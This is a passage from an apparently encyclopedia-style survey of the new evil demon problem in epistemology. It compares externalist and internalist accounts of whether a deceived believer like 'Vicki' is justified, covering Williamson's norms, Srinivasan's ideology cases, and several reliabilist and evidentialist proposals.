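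On this view only compliance with the primary norm justifies a belief, so Vicki's belief is unjustified. She complies with the tertiary norm, which gives her what Williamson calls a "cast-iron excuse". But he insists, in a passage Egeland quotes, that "excusable failure is not normatively equivalent to success".

This partly answers Gerken. The account covers promises as well as beliefs, and it does not excuse everyone. A victim in a vat who ignores his experiences and believes whatever he likes has no excuse, because someone disposed to believe only what he knows would not do that.

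### Whether an excuse can explain why Vicki's belief seems better

Daniel Greco (2021) and Cristina Ballarini (2022), both of whom Graham cites, have criticised the claim that internalists confuse blamelessness with justification. The claim is hard to defend if Vicki is merely blameless, because Boris is blameless too and few people are tempted to call his belief justified.

Egeland supports this point with three victims of deception that James Pryor described in 2001. The first ignores his perceptual evidence and believes whatever he feels like believing, so he is neither justified nor blameless. The second does his best to follow his evidence but fails because brainwashing or a drug has distorted his reasoning, so he is blameless but unjustified. The third forms the beliefs that his perceptual evidence supports, and Pryor counts him as both blameless and justified. Boris resembles the second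 victim, and Vicki resembles the third. Egeland objects that Williamson's account puts Boris and Vicki in the same category, although Boris's reasoning fails and Vicki only has misleading experiences.

Williamson's own example of Connie, a competent mathematician, shows the difficulty. A device is emitting waves that occasionally scramble her short-term memory, and after one scrambled calculation she confidently announces that 179 is and is not prime. The device has done no permanent damage, so she is still disposed to form her mathematical beliefs properly, and she is trying to do so. But her belief is a contradiction, and hardly anyone would call it justified. Egeland concludes that a theory on which Vicki and Connie both simply have excuses does not account for a difference between them.

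Dykstra explains in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?* that Williamson takes the beliefs in cases like Connie's to be intuitively unjustified even though they satisfy the tertiary norm. If there are such beliefs, satisfying that norm is not enough for justification, so Vicki's belief could satisfy it and still be unjustified. Dykstra objects that Williamson states the norm only roughly, and that the beliefs in these cases do not satisfy a more careful version of it. This seems plausible for Connie. She has the right disposition, but the device interferes with it, so her belief is not one that the disposition itself would lead anyone to form.

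| Belief | Primary norm: it is knowledge | Secondary norm: the believer is disposed to comply | Tertiary norm: someone so disposed would believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norma's, that there is a duck | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Vicki's, that there is a duck | Broken | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Connie's, that 179 is and is not prime | Broken | Satisfied | Satisfied as Williamson states it, broken if Dykstra is right |

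If Williamson states the tertiary norm loosely, he can argue that satisfying it does not justify a belief, but he can't use it to explain why Vicki's belief seems better than Connie's. If he states it strictly, he can explain the difference, because Vicki satisfies the norm and Connie breaks it. But then he no longer has an example of an unjustified belief that satisfies the norm, and an internalist can propose that a belief is justified just when it satisfies the norm. Dykstra concludes that we need another reason to think that the tertiary norm does not confer justification.

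Littlejohn resists Pryor's conclusion differently. He warns against inferring that a person's defence must be a justification because it differs from some standard excuse, a form of reasoning he calls a contrast argument. Excuses can differ greatly from one another; Austin's include accidents, slips of the tongue or hand, and being under someone's influence. Vicki's situation is certainly unlike Boris's, but this does not show that she has a justification.

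In *On Justifications and Excuses*, Madison defends the internalist against this reply. According to Egeland, he suggests strengthening the premise to the claim that the victim's beliefs are not merely blameless, excusable or exempt from assessment. The conclusion that they are justified then follows more easily. But an externalist who thinks Vicki has an unusually good excuse will reject the stronger premise, so the internalist still has to argue for it.

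A more promising explanation of the difference starts with what makes Vicki's excuse so good. Littlejohn regards rationality as crucial to some standard excuses, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops a similar thought. We do not hold infants or brainwashed people to the usual standards, because they lack the competence to follow them. When we excuse a competent adult for a mistaken belief, we do so because she arrived at it rationally. So Vicki has an excuse because she reasoned well, whereas Boris escapes blame because he was unable to.

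An excuse can therefore explain why Vicki's belief seems better than a brainwashed one, if the explanation rests on her rationality and not just on the absence of blame. Internalists and externalists would then agree that her belief is rational and that this matters, but they would still disagree about whether a rational belief can break a norm of belief. To settle that, externalists need a positive argument that the norm requires reliability or knowledge, and internalists need an argument that it requires neither.

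### Whether Norma has more evidence

Cohen's defence of (1) depended on whether a belief is appropriate to the available evidence. Many philosophers assume that Norma and Vicki have the same evidence because they have the same experiences. Williamson rejects this assumption. He holds that a person's evidence is everything she knows and nothing else, a thesis philosophers abbreviate as E=K.

Norma knows that there is a duck on the pond, so on this view that fact is part of her evidence. Vicki cannot know that there is a duck, because there isn't one. She knows only that she seems to see a duck, and Norma knows the same about herself. Norma therefore has more evidence than Vicki, although neither could tell by reflection alone which of them had more.

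E=K does not entail that Vicki's belief is unjustified. Her knowledge of her experiences might still make it probable that there is a duck, which many philosophers think is enough for justification. Williamson bases his denial that she is justified on his primary norm. Someone can also accept only part of his view of evidence. Egeland reports that Littlejohn rejects E=K but is sympathetic to the idea that only truths can be evidence.

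Nicholas Silins argued in 2005 that theories on which Norma has more evidence than Vicki have the unwelcome consequence that Vicki's confidence can be better justified, even though she is deceived. Suppose that Norma, who can see a duck on the pond, is 90% confident that it is there. Vicki must be equally confident, since the two are duplicates. Given E=K, Norma's evidence includes the fact that there is a duck, so the probability of a duck given her evidence is 1. Vicki's evidence includes only that there seems to be a duck, and we can suppose that this makes the probability 0.9. If a person should be as confident as her evidence supports, Vicki's confidence is exactly right, while Norma's is 0.1 too low.

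Hardly anyone wants to say this, even among philosophers who think that Vicki's beliefs are unjustified. A defender of E=K can deny that confidence should always match probability on the evidence. People know many things without being completely certain of them, and it seems harsh to criticise them all for lacking confidence. But the defender then needs another account of how evidence affects how confident a person should be. The example also concerns degrees of confidence, not outright belief, so it doesn't settle whether Norma's belief that there is a duck is better than Vicki's.

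Egeland uses his two ring collectors in another argument that mental duplicates share their evidence. Blaire's knowledge that her seller is trustworthy includes a belief that he is. Egeland argues that this belief is enough to explain why she has the seller's trustworthiness as evidence, so the other things that make it knowledge, such as its truth, do not contribute to her having that evidence. Claire, whom a con artist deceived, has the same belief, so she has the same evidence.

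Someone who accepts E=K will deny that the belief is enough. On this view, a person who only believes that a seller is trustworthy has at most the evidence that she believes it. So the argument clarifies what the two sides disagree about but is unlikely to change anyone's mind. Egeland also mentions a technical problem for his view. Probability theory normally requires a person's evidence to be consistent, and if falsehoods can be evidence, some of them may contradict each other. He suggests that inconsistent propositions never count as evidence, but admits that this would be ad hoc unless someone finds a reason for it.

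Scientific practice seems to support Williamson here. Scientists usually describe their evidence as facts known or available to everyone in the field, such as experimental results, rather than as their own experiences. Egeland grants this but suspects that, if pressed with sceptical scenarios, scientists would instead describe their evidence as what they believe or accept.

*The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (2025), a chapter in a volume of essays honouring Cohen, takes a middle position. It argues that typical evidence, in science and elsewhere, includes publicly known facts about the world, which a radically deceived person would not have. But it also argues that evidence is not limited to knowledge, and that very different things can serve as evidence in different circumstances. It concludes that radically deceived people are often in a position to have justified beliefs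 about their surroundings.

In the park case, this view allows Vicki's belief to be justified even though Norma has evidence that Vicki lacks. It fits the weaker intuition that Vicki has enough justification, though not necessarily as much as Norma. A philosopher can therefore accept an externalist account of evidence without saying that Vicki merely has an excuse.

### People misled by an oppressive ideology

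Most philosophers who argue for excuses start from Vicki's case and try to explain away the intuition that she is justified. Srinivasan instead starts from cases in which she thinks intuition favours externalism.

In Srinivasan's central case, Radha lives in rural India with a husband who regularly beats her. Her parents, elders and friends agree that it must be her fault, and nobody she knows has ever said otherwise. She reflects thoroughly and concludes that she deserves the beatings. Srinivasan judges that Radha has an obvious excuse for this belief but no justification, because a patriarchal illusion has cut her off from the moral facts.

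Srinivasan argues that Radha is in the same position as Vicki, the brain in a vat. Both are victims of a systematic illusion, believe what seems true to them, and neglect no evidence. If such blameless thinking does not justify Radha's belief, it is hard to see why it should justify Vicki's.

In two further cases, the same kind of ideology has not misled the believer. Nour, a British woman of Arab descent, has dinner with a friend's father and comes away convinced that he is racist, though she can't say why. He is racist, and she has unconsciously picked up on subtle cues in his behaviour. Charles, from a working-class family, correctly believes that fellows at his Oxford college have treated him in classist ways. He keeps this belief even though the Master, whose judgement he has good reason to trust, assures him that he is being oversensitive. Srinivasan judges that both are justified because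 they are reliably sensitive to the facts.

Nour closely resembles BonJour's clairvoyant, whose belief many philosophers consider unjustified. Srinivasan compares Charles with Mary, who correctly sees that a sculpture in a gallery is red. An assistant then tells her, falsely, that a hidden red light would make anything there look red. Most epistemologists think that Mary's belief loses its justification if she ignores this testimony, and Goldman's condition about defeaters implies the same. *Justification, conformity, and the norm of belief* (2020) similarly argues that a justified believer must not only comply with the knowledge norm but do so for sufficient and undefeated reasons. If so, Mary and Charles might both know something without being justified in believing it.

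Radha's case is the most relevant to Vicki's, because both have false beliefs that fit their evidence. How strongly it supports a conclusion about Vicki depends on whether people share Srinivasan's judgement about Radha and whether the two cases are really alike.

Srinivasan supports her judgement about Radha with her own intuition rather than a survey. The blog post *Srinivasan's "radical externalism"* agrees with her verdicts, or at least finds a sense of "justified" in which they are correct. It also finds another sense in which every true belief is justified, so the intuitions may concern more than one notion. Egeland judges a similar case differently. He imagines a girl called Jane, whom otherwise reliable people have misled all her life about how to enter paradise, and he thinks her false religious belief is clearly justified. Like Radha, Jane has followed the only testimony available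 to her.

An internalist could also say that Radha's thinking has gone wrong in a way that Vicki's has not. Some philosophers believe that any minimally competent person can discover certain moral truths by reflection, including that nobody deserves a beating from her husband. If so, Radha has not reflected adequately, whereas no amount of reflection could reveal to Vicki that there is no duck. Srinivasan finds this implausible, since many real people like Radha seem to have thought about the matter as well as they can.

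A more modest version of the objection does not require such confidence in reflection. In Srinivasan's description, the illusion affects Radha's feelings of shame and remorse, her attempts at rational reflection, and the testimony she hears. Radha may therefore be closer to Pryor's second victim, whose reasoning a drug has distorted, than to Vicki, whose reasoning is intact. An internalist could then accept that Radha is unjustified but maintain that Vicki is justified. Srinivasan would reply that Radha reasons correctly from what she has, though the description of the case is compatible with Radha's reasoning being either distorted or intact.

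Politics might also distort the judgement, because it is uncomfortable to say that Radha justifiably believes she deserves violence. Srinivasan tests this with a case that goes against her own politics. Thomas grows up in a community where everyone thinks abortion is permissible, but he believes it is wrong. In the story, abortion really is wrong, and he is sensitive to this fact. Srinivasan thinks abortion is permissible, but she still judges that Thomas's belief is justified in the story. This is some evidence that political sympathy does not produce her verdict on Charles, whose case resembles Thomas's. It is weaker evidence about Radha's case, because her belief is false while Thomas's is true.

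A false belief that offends nobody would be a better test, and Srinivasan mentions one in a footnote. A woman falsely believes that she deserves the last slice of cake, based on her instincts, her careful deliberation and what her friends and family tell her. Srinivasan suspects that internalists will be much more willing to call this belief justified than Radha's. An internalist might take this as a sign that moral discomfort is influencing the verdict on Radha, since both women are wrong and both follow their evidence. A reliabilist can reply that friends and family are usually good guides to who deserves cake, whereas Radha's whole community is a bad guide to how husbands may treat their wives. Vicki's senses are also a bad guide, so by the same reasoning her belief should get the same verdict as Radha's.

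Srinivasan does not claim that intuitions about such cases prove externalism by themselves. She also thinks externalism is useful for explaining injustice, because it traces a person's lack of justification to the social system around her rather than to a failing of her own. Pettigrew (2021) replies in *Radical epistemology, structural explanations, and epistemic weaponry* that the internalist's notion of justification works equally well in such explanations. For example, one can explain Radha's situation by saying that her society has given her evidence that justifies believing a terrible falsehood.

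Pettigrew adds that we need the internalist notion to help people defend themselves against "epistemic weapons" such as gaslighting, in which one person manipulates another into distrusting her own judgement. He concludes that there is more than one legitimate concept of justification. On his view, Vicki's beliefs can be justified in an internalist sense and unjustified in an externalist one, and which sense we should use depends on why we are assessing them.

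## Reliability measured in other worlds

Reliabilists who think that Vicki's belief about the duck is justified, and not merely excusable, measure the reliability of her perception somewhere other than in the vat. Leaving defeaters aside, they all hold that a belief is justified if and only if the process that formed it is reliable in circumstances C, but they disagree about what C is. A good choice of C has to give plausible verdicts on every possible believer, and it needs some rationale beyond giving the desired verdict on Vicki.

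### Surroundings that nobody has manipulated

Goldman suggested one choice of C in 1979. As Graham describes it, justification depends on whether a process is reliable in environments that nobody has manipulated. The vat does not count, because the computer controls everything Vicki sees and hears. Taking experience at face value is reliable outside the laboratory, where nobody interferes, so her belief about the duck is justified.

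The restriction also helps with kind demons. Suppose a demon makes people's wishes come true, so that wishful thinking usually leads to true beliefs. The simple theory implies that these beliefs are justified, which seems wrong. The revised theory avoids this implication because wishful thinking is unreliable when nobody is granting wishes.

But manipulation can also make a respectable process reliable. Graham imagines that a benevolent God designed the universe and keeps human perception working. Perception would then be reliable only because of manipulation, yet it would be strange to conclude that nobody has ever been justified in believing what they see. He also mentions electric light, which changes our surroundings at night without making our beliefs unjustified. This example is weaker because our eyes also work in daylight.

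Goldman could reply that only deceptive manipulation matters. But Beddor imagines a world where naturally occurring mirages and optical illusions are so common that vision is unreliable. Suppose the people there are as unsuspecting as Vicki. If we measure reliability in the natural surroundings of each believer's own world, they are not justified in believing what they see, whereas Vicki is. It is hard to see why justification should depend on whether illusions come from a computer or from natural causes.

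### Worlds that match our general beliefs

In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if and only if the process that formed it is reliable in normal worlds. A world is normal if it fits our general beliefs about the actual world, such as beliefs about what sorts of objects and events there are. We also believe that perception is a good guide to our immediate surroundings, so taking experience at face value is reliable in normal worlds. Vicki's belief is therefore justified, and so are the beliefs of people in the mirage world.

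Goldman gave up this theory two years later. According to Graham, one reason was that there were too many ways to choose which general beliefs count. Whichever beliefs he chose, dramatically different worlds might fit them, and it was unclear whether a process had to be reliable in all of those worlds. It was also unclear who "we" are, since the word might cover everyone who has ever lived or only philosophers writing in English today.

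Pollock and Cruz added that the theory does not require our general beliefs to be justified. Suppose nearly everyone believed that dreams foretell the future. Dreams would then foretell the future in every normal world, so the theory would count anyone who trusted a dream as justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related complaint from Christopher Peacocke, that the theory makes it trivial that our general beliefs are justified, although whether they are justified seems to be a serious question. And if some of our general beliefs contradict each other, as Graham thinks likely, there is no world in which all of them are true, and so no normal world in which to measure reliability.

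Choosing the general beliefs more carefully might fix these problems. Cohen thought of a harder counterexample, which Goldman published in 1988. In a distant possible world, aliens detect clairvoyance waves, which work much like light or sound and give them feelings about what is happening far away. These feelings are nearly always accurate. Surely the aliens can be justified in trusting them, just as we can be justified in trusting our eyes. But in normal worlds there are no such waves and clairvoyance is unreliable, so the theory implies that the aliens' beliefs are unjustified. Goldman concluded that it "seems wise to abandon" the theory, and turned to his distinction between strong and weak justification.

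### The actual world

According to actual-world reliabilism, which Graham finds in several of Goldman's other papers, a belief in any possible world is justified if and only if the process that formed it is reliable in the actual world. Our opinions about the actual world are not part of the definition. If Norma's park is in our world, and our world is roughly as we think it is, then taking experience at face value is reliable here, and Vicki's belief is justified whichever world her vat is in.

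The theory also offers a response to BonJour's case of Norman, a clairvoyant who has reliable hunches but no reason to trust them. Beddor notes that people in our world who form beliefs on such hunches are usually wrong. If we measure the reliability of clairvoyance in our world, Norman's belief is unjustified, as BonJour thought.

The same reasoning applies to the aliens, whose clairvoyance is also unreliable in our world because there are no waves here for it to detect. Graham takes this to refute the theory, since there are possible ways of finding things out that our world doesn't contain.

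It is also unclear how to assess the reliability of a process that nobody in our world has ever used. Lehrer imagines a man called Truetemp, whose surgeon secretly put a device in his brain that gives him very accurate beliefs about the temperature. Truetemp doesn't know why he has these beliefs, and Lehrer judges that they are unjustified. The device has never existed in the actual world, so Beddor considers measuring its reliability in the most similar worlds where it does exist. But it is reliable in those worlds, so the theory would count Truetemp's beliefs as justified, contrary to Lehrer's judgment.

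### Sosa's two kinds of justification

The case of the aliens suggests measuring reliability where the believer is, whereas Vicki's case suggests measuring it here. In *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue* (1991), Ernest Sosa does both. He defines an intellectual virtue as a disposition to believe correctly about some subject matter, under certain conditions, in a certain environment. Human eyesight is a virtue relative to the surface of the earth, because people there are usually right about the colours and shapes of things they see in good light at arm's length. Someone who leaves that environment keeps the disposition as long as nothing relevant changes inside her, because she would still usually be right if she were back there.

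On this view, justification is also relative to an environment. Relative to our environment, Vicki's way of forming beliefs is a virtue and her belief about the duck is justified, but relative to the demon's environment, her method is not a virtue and her belief is unjustified.

Sosa thinks this gives Vicki more than Goldman's weak justification does. He imagines demons who throw dice to decide which beliefs to implant in a victim. By coincidence, the beliefs fit together perfectly, but they have nothing to do with the victim's experience. For example, he believes there is a piece of black coal in front of him while he seems to see a snowball. He cannot discover that his beliefs come from an unreliable source, so they are weakly justified, but something has clearly gone wrong inside him, which is not true of Vicki. Unlike his, her way of forming beliefs would serve her well in an ordinary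 park. The same test separates her from Boris, whose brainwashed belief about the duck was also blameless.

Sosa later gave names to the two kinds of justification. As Graham reports the definitions from 2001 and 2003:

- A belief is **apt-justified** in a world if and only if it comes from an intellectual virtue that would produce a high ratio of true beliefs in that world.
- A belief is **adroit-justified** in a world if and only if it comes from an intellectual virtue that would produce a high ratio of true beliefs in our actual world.

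Norma's belief has both kinds of justification, Vicki's is only adroit-justified, and the aliens' beliefs are only apt-justified. (Sosa has used the words differently since 2007. He now calls a belief apt when it is true because of the believer's skill, as an archer's shot is apt when it hits the target because she shoots well, so every apt belief is also adroit.)

Goldman objected in 1993 that ordinary people do not assess beliefs relative to different environments in this way. This is a problem if Sosa wants to explain people's intuitions, but less so if he is recommending a distinction they ought to draw.

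Graham's more serious objection concerns the phrase "our actual world". Sosa treats the phrase as indexical, so what it refers to depends on who uses it, as with "here". We speak truly when we call Vicki's belief adroit-justified, because we are talking about reliability in our world, but she speaks falsely when she says the same of herself, because she is talking about reliability in hers. Graham thinks she should be able to say truly that her belief is justified. He also thinks we should be able to say this of the aliens' beliefs, but the aliens can truly call their own beliefs adroit-justified and we can't.

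Beddor makes a similar objection to what he calls attributor reliabilism, the view that whether a belief is justified depends on reliability in the world from which someone assesses it. On this view, if the demon said that our perceptual beliefs are unjustified, his claim would be true as assessed from his world. A defender can reply that we have no clear intuitions about such remote speakers and naturally judge what they say from our own world.

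That reply seems reasonable for the demon but less convincing for Vicki. When she thinks she is justified in believing there is a duck, she thinks exactly what Norma thinks. People who accept that deception makes no difference to justification will find it odd that Norma is right about this and Vicki is wrong. Those who don't accept it can agree with Sosa that Vicki is mistaken about her own justification, but then they have little reason to adopt his solution.

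Sosa could say that the aliens' beliefs are apt-justified, even though we cannot call them adroit-justified. Graham replies with another case, in which someone captures an alien and puts it in a vat, where a computer gives it misleading feelings of clairvoyance. Its clairvoyance is reliable neither in the vat nor in our world, so we cannot call its beliefs justified in either sense. Yet the alien seems to be in exactly the same position as Vicki.

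### Comesaña's indexical reliabilism

In 2002 Juan Comesaña tried to get the benefits of Sosa's distinction without saying that "justified" has two senses. On his indexical reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if the process that formed it is *actually* reliable, and "actually" can refer to different worlds. Ball and Blome-Tillmann, in *Indexical Reliabilism and the New Evil Demon*, discuss two examples that Comesaña takes from David Lewis. In "If Max ate less, he would be thinner than he actually is", the word refers to the real world. In "If Max ate less, he would actually enjoy himself more", it refers to the imagined situation.

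The truth of the sentence "Taking experience at face value is actually reliable" depends on which world we take as actual. The rows of this table give the world we take as actual, and the columns give the world in which we evaluate the sentence.

| World taken as actual | Evaluated in the good world, where Norma is | Evaluated in the demon world, where Vicki is |
|---|---|---|
| The good world | True | True |
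| The demon world | False | False |

If we treat our own world as actual throughout, we read along the top row. The sentence is true in Vicki's column, so Comesaña calls her belief "horizontally" justified. If we instead treat each world as actual when evaluating the sentence there, we read down the diagonal. There the sentence is true for Norma but false for Vicki, so Vicki's belief is not "diagonally" justified. Horizontal justification corresponds to Sosa's adroit justification, and diagonal justification to his apt justification.

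Comesaña concludes that the argument against reliabilism equivocates. As Faria (2017) explains in *Dois exorcismos para afastar o novo génio maligno*, (1), the claim that Vicki's beliefs are no less justified than Norma's, is false on the diagonal reading. On the horizontal reading (1) is true, but so is the claim that an actually reliable process formed Vicki's beliefs, because the process is reliable in our world. The critic needs a single reading on which (1) is true and Vicki's process is unreliable, and neither reading provides that.

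Comesaña also uses the two readings to explain why scepticism appeals to people although it is false. When we imagine Vicki in a merely possible world, we keep our own world as the actual one, and her beliefs come out justified. But the sceptic asks us to suppose that we are in a vat now, which requires taking the demon world as actual. This moves us to the bottom row, where nobody's perceptual beliefs are justified. So there is some truth in the thought that if we are deceived, our beliefs are unjustified. It doesn't follow that they are unjustified, because we may not be deceived. This could explain why the sceptic's story is unsettling, but it doesn't settle whether we are deceived.

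Ball and Blome-Tillmann think that Comesaña misapplies the theory of language he takes from Robert Stalnaker. When we make a claim about Vicki, we want to know whether it is true in the world where we make it. In the table, the top row and the diagonal share the cell for the good world, because any speaker's row meets the diagonal at the speaker's own world. The two readings of our claim therefore have the same truth value in our world, so Vicki cannot be justified on one reading and not on the other.

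Comesaña might answer that claims about Vicki are really claims about what would be true if someone were in a vat. This moves the evaluation to the demon world, where the readings do differ. Ball and Blome-Tillmann reply that "actually" must then either have two meanings or fit into the sentence in two ways. Either way, the sentence is ambiguous, which Comesaña wanted to avoid.

They also describe a case in which the speaker and the deceived person are in the same world. Mr Anderson, the hero of the film *The Matrix*, has escaped from his vat and wonders whether his earlier beliefs were as justified as his present ones. Comesaña could say that a justified belief comes from a process that is actually reliable "here and now", which would let Mr Anderson say truly that his old beliefs were justified. But if he had said "My beliefs are justified" while he was still in the vat, his claim would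 have been false on this account, because the process was not reliable there and then. Anyone who thinks that deceived people are justified should think that his claim would have been true.

*A Challenge for Indexical Reliabilism* (Ask Zaar, 2024) defends indexical reliabilism against some of its critics but still finds it untenable as it stands. Its supporters need to describe a linguistic mechanism for "actually reliable" that keeps the theory from collapsing into one with two concepts of justification. A philosopher who accepts two concepts can ignore this demand, but she then holds Sosa's view and faces its problem about the alien in the vat.

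### Worlds that fit the believer's experience

David Henderson and Terry Horgan choose a much wider range of circumstances. Their transglobal reliabilism requires a process to be reliable across a wide range of the worlds in which a person could have experiences like ours. Norma and Vicki have the same experiences, so the same range applies to both, and they must be equally justified regardless of which of them is speaking. Henderson and Horgan think that taking experience at face value, with suitable monitoring by the rest of the mind, is reliable across that range, and that Vicki's beliefs are therefore justified.

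For every world in which someone's experiences are accurate, there is another in which a demon gives her the same experiences and they are misleading. Counting worlds therefore does not show that perception is reliable in most of them, so Henderson and Horgan need a reason to give the demon worlds less weight.

Reliabilists could say that demon worlds are contrived or abnormal, but they would then need an account of normality that avoids the problems with Goldman's. They could instead say that demon worlds are improbable given our experiences, but their theory would then rely on a notion of what experience supports, and reliability alone would not explain warrant.

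### Four test cases

Someone who thinks deception does not remove justification will want Vicki's beliefs to count as justified, whether we judge them or she does. They will want the same verdict for the clairvoyant aliens and the alien in the vat. The table gives the verdicts, and we judge in every column except the one where Vicki judges herself.

| Is the belief justified? | Vicki, judged by us | Vicki, judged by herself | Aliens in their own world | Alien in a vat |
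|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reliabilism | No | No | Yes | No |
| Unmanipulated environments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normal worlds | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Actual world, always meaning ours | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sosa's adroit justification; Comesaña's horizontal reading | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sosa's apt justification; Comesaña's diagonal reading | No | No | Yes | No |
| Transglobal reliabilism | Yes, if demon worlds count for little | Same as when we judge | Unclear | Same as for the other aliens |

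The row for unmanipulated environments assumes that we measure reliability in the believer's own world and that part of that world is outside anyone's control. Under the normal-worlds theory, Vicki reaches the same verdict when she judges herself, because she shares Norma's general beliefs. Under transglobal reliabilism, the verdict on the aliens depends on how many of the worlds that fit their experience contain clairvoyance waves, and on how much weight those worlds get.

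Only Goldman's appeal to unmanipulated environments gets a positive verdict in all four columns, but it has trouble with a benevolent God and with natural mirages. So a theory can handle these four cases and still be wrong. The table suggests that Goldman's appeal does better than the others here because it lets the reference circumstances vary with the believer, so we test eyesight where there is light and clairvoyance where there are clairvoyance waves. Tyler Burge's theory also does this by using the conditions that are normal for each faculty, and home-world reliabilism does it by using the environment that gives a person's thoughts their content.

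### Reliability as a disposition

Baysan (2017), in *A New Response to the New Evil Demon Problem*, argues that reliabilists never needed to revise the simple theory. He points out that "reliable", like "fragile", names a disposition, and a thing can have a disposition that it never shows. In an example from Lewis, a sorcerer guards a fragile vase and casts a spell whenever anything strikes it, so it never breaks. The vase is still fragile, because it would break if the sorcerer were not there.

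Similarly, Lily is disposed to tell the truth, but a mind-controlling villain makes her lie whenever she speaks. Baysan holds that she is still reliable and that the villain merely prevents her from showing it. He thinks the demon does the same to its victim's perception. Taking experience at face value is disposed to produce true beliefs, even in the vat, where the computer always interferes. Vicki's belief about the duck therefore comes from a reliable process and is justified according to the simple theory.

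In *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon*, Madison (2021) argues that a process's reliability depends on what it would produce in some range of circumstances, rather than on whether it has mostly produced true beliefs so far. If a surgeon gave a patient a perfect ability to add and the patient died before using it, the ability would have been reliable despite having no track record. A student who happens to guess every answer in a quiz correctly has an excellent track record, but guessing is still unreliable.

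In one argument, Madison imagines a demon so powerful and determined that he deceives our counterparts in every world they inhabit. Madison thinks a vase would no longer be fragile if God had promised never to let it break, because it could not break. Likewise, a process that cannot produce true beliefs is not disposed to produce them. But this argument seems to need a process that only the demon's victims use. If the process is taking experience at face value, Norma uses it too, and it leads her to the truth.

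His other argument is more convincing. According to Baysan, a reliable process produces mostly true beliefs "in the right circumstances", which must exclude a deceiving demon. So Vicki's belief is justified because of how her process performs in a special set of worlds. As Madison says, this is another theory that measures reliability in worlds other than the believer's own, which is the kind of theory Baysan had hoped to avoid. The comparison with the vase makes this easy to miss, because a vase's fragility plausibly depends on its own structure, while whether a process leads to truth also depends on the surroundings.

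Everyone has a rough idea of which circumstances count when judging whether something is fragile. Baysan observes that the windows of the Popemobile are not fragile just because an atomic bomb would shatter them. It is less clear which circumstances count when judging whether a way of forming beliefs is reliable. Wishful thinking would also produce true beliefs if a kind demon granted wishes. Baysan has to explain why the park is the right place to test perception while the kind demon's world is the wrong place to test wishful thinking. Goldman was trying to solve the same problem with his theories.

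Madison also asks why justification would be worth having if all of a person's justified beliefs could be false. The simple theory, as most people understand it, can easily answer that we want true beliefs, and beliefs from a reliable process are usually true. On Baysan's version, Vicki could spend her whole life forming justified beliefs about her surroundings without getting closer to the truth about them. The same holds for every theory on which her beliefs are justified because of how perception works in other worlds. Defenders of these theories need to explain why perception's success in other worlds should count in favour of a belief she forms in the vat.

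### Adding evidence to reliability

Some philosophers combine reliabilism with its main rival, evidentialism. In *Evidentialist Reliabilism* (2010), Comesaña proposes that a justified belief must be based on evidence the believer has, and forming that belief on that evidence must be a reliable process. Vicki bases her belief about the duck on her experience of seeming to see one. Boris bases his on nothing, so the theory can explain why his belief is worse. It also offers a solution to the generality problem, because the process that matters is always "believing this on the basis of that evidence".

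The hybrid theory must still specify the circumstances in which reliability is measured, because believing that there is a duck on the basis of seeming to see one is reliable in the park but unreliable in the vat. Comesaña again requires the process to be *actually* reliable, so the hybrid theory is open to the same two readings as his earlier theory, and to the same dispute about them.

Faria keeps the two ingredients separate. A belief is subjectively justified if it is an appropriate response to the believer's evidence and she has no undefeated defeaters. It is objectively justified if it comes from a properly working faculty that reliably forms such beliefs on such evidence in normal conditions. He uses the distinction to answer a case from Fumerton, in which a demon designs someone from the start to be deceived. This person's beliefs can be subjectively but not objectively justified,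 whereas Vicki's are justified in both ways if her faculties are ordinary human ones. Only objective justification requires choosing the circumstances in which to measure reliability, and Faria chooses normal conditions.

Beddor is cautiously optimistic about hybrids, though he thinks many existing ones either leave some of reliabilism's problems unsolved or give up what made it attractive. Part of the attraction was that reliabilism explains justification without using other epistemic notions. Evidentialism uses two, so it has to explain what it is to *have* evidence and what it is for evidence to *support* a belief. Beddor suggests that a reliabilist could help explain both.

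Beddor mentions two proposals about what evidence a person has. On the first, her evidence consists of the mental states about which she can reliably form beliefs. Vicki's introspection works as well in the vat as Norma's does in the park, so they have the same experiences as evidence even if we measure each woman's reliability in her own environment. On the second, a person's evidence is whatever serves as input to her reliable processes. Vicki's visual experiences then count as evidence for her only if we measure the reliability of her perception outside the vat.

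Support is more difficult. Many evidentialists say that evidence supports a belief when it makes the belief sufficiently probable. Suppose that before Vicki looks at the pond, she gives a probability of 0.2 to there being a duck in view. She gives a probability of 0.0001 to there being no duck but a computer that is about to make her seem to see one. Suppose also that she would be certain to have the experience in either case, and could not have it in any other. Once she has it, she should divide both figures by their sum, 0.2001:

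- Probability of a duck: 0.2 ÷ 0.2001 ≈ 0.9995
- Probability of a deceiving computer: 0.0001 ÷ 0.2001 ≈ 0.0005

Her experience has made both possibilities about five times as probable as before. The duck is still 2,000 times as probable as the computer, but that was already true before she looked. Someone who started with the two probabilities reversed would end up almost certain of the computer.

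The evidentialist therefore has to say which starting probabilities are the right ones. Beddor argues that they can't be whatever probabilities a person happens to have. Someone who starts out certain that space invaders are among us, and that only tin hats protect us, will remain certain whatever compatible evidence she gets, but her evidence surely doesn't support her belief. But if only rational starting probabilities count, the evidentialist has used one epistemic notion to explain another.

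A hybrid theorist could avoid this by basing the probabilities on how often people who seem to see a duck are actually looking at one. That is usually the case in Norma's world and almost never in Vicki's, so the theorist has to say which world's frequency to use. The theorist can avoid choosing by treating evidential support as a notion that needs no further explanation. But then the evidence justifies Vicki's belief, and the reliability of her perception, in the park or anywhere else, no longer matters.

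## Warrant from the function of a faculty

The heart is for pumping blood, and eyesight seems to be for finding out what is around us. Proper functionalists hold that a belief is warranted only if the faculty that formed it was working as it should, given what the faculty is for. Doctors and biologists already talk about what organs are for, so if proper functionalists are right, reliabilists have a principled reason to measure each faculty's reliability in the surroundings that suit it.

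The best-known version is Plantinga's *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), which sets out to explain knowledge-level warrant, the kind that turns true beliefs into knowledge. Michael Bergmann, Tyler Burge and Graham have used similar ideas to explain justification, and on their theories Vicki's belief about the duck is justified.

### Plantinga's analysis

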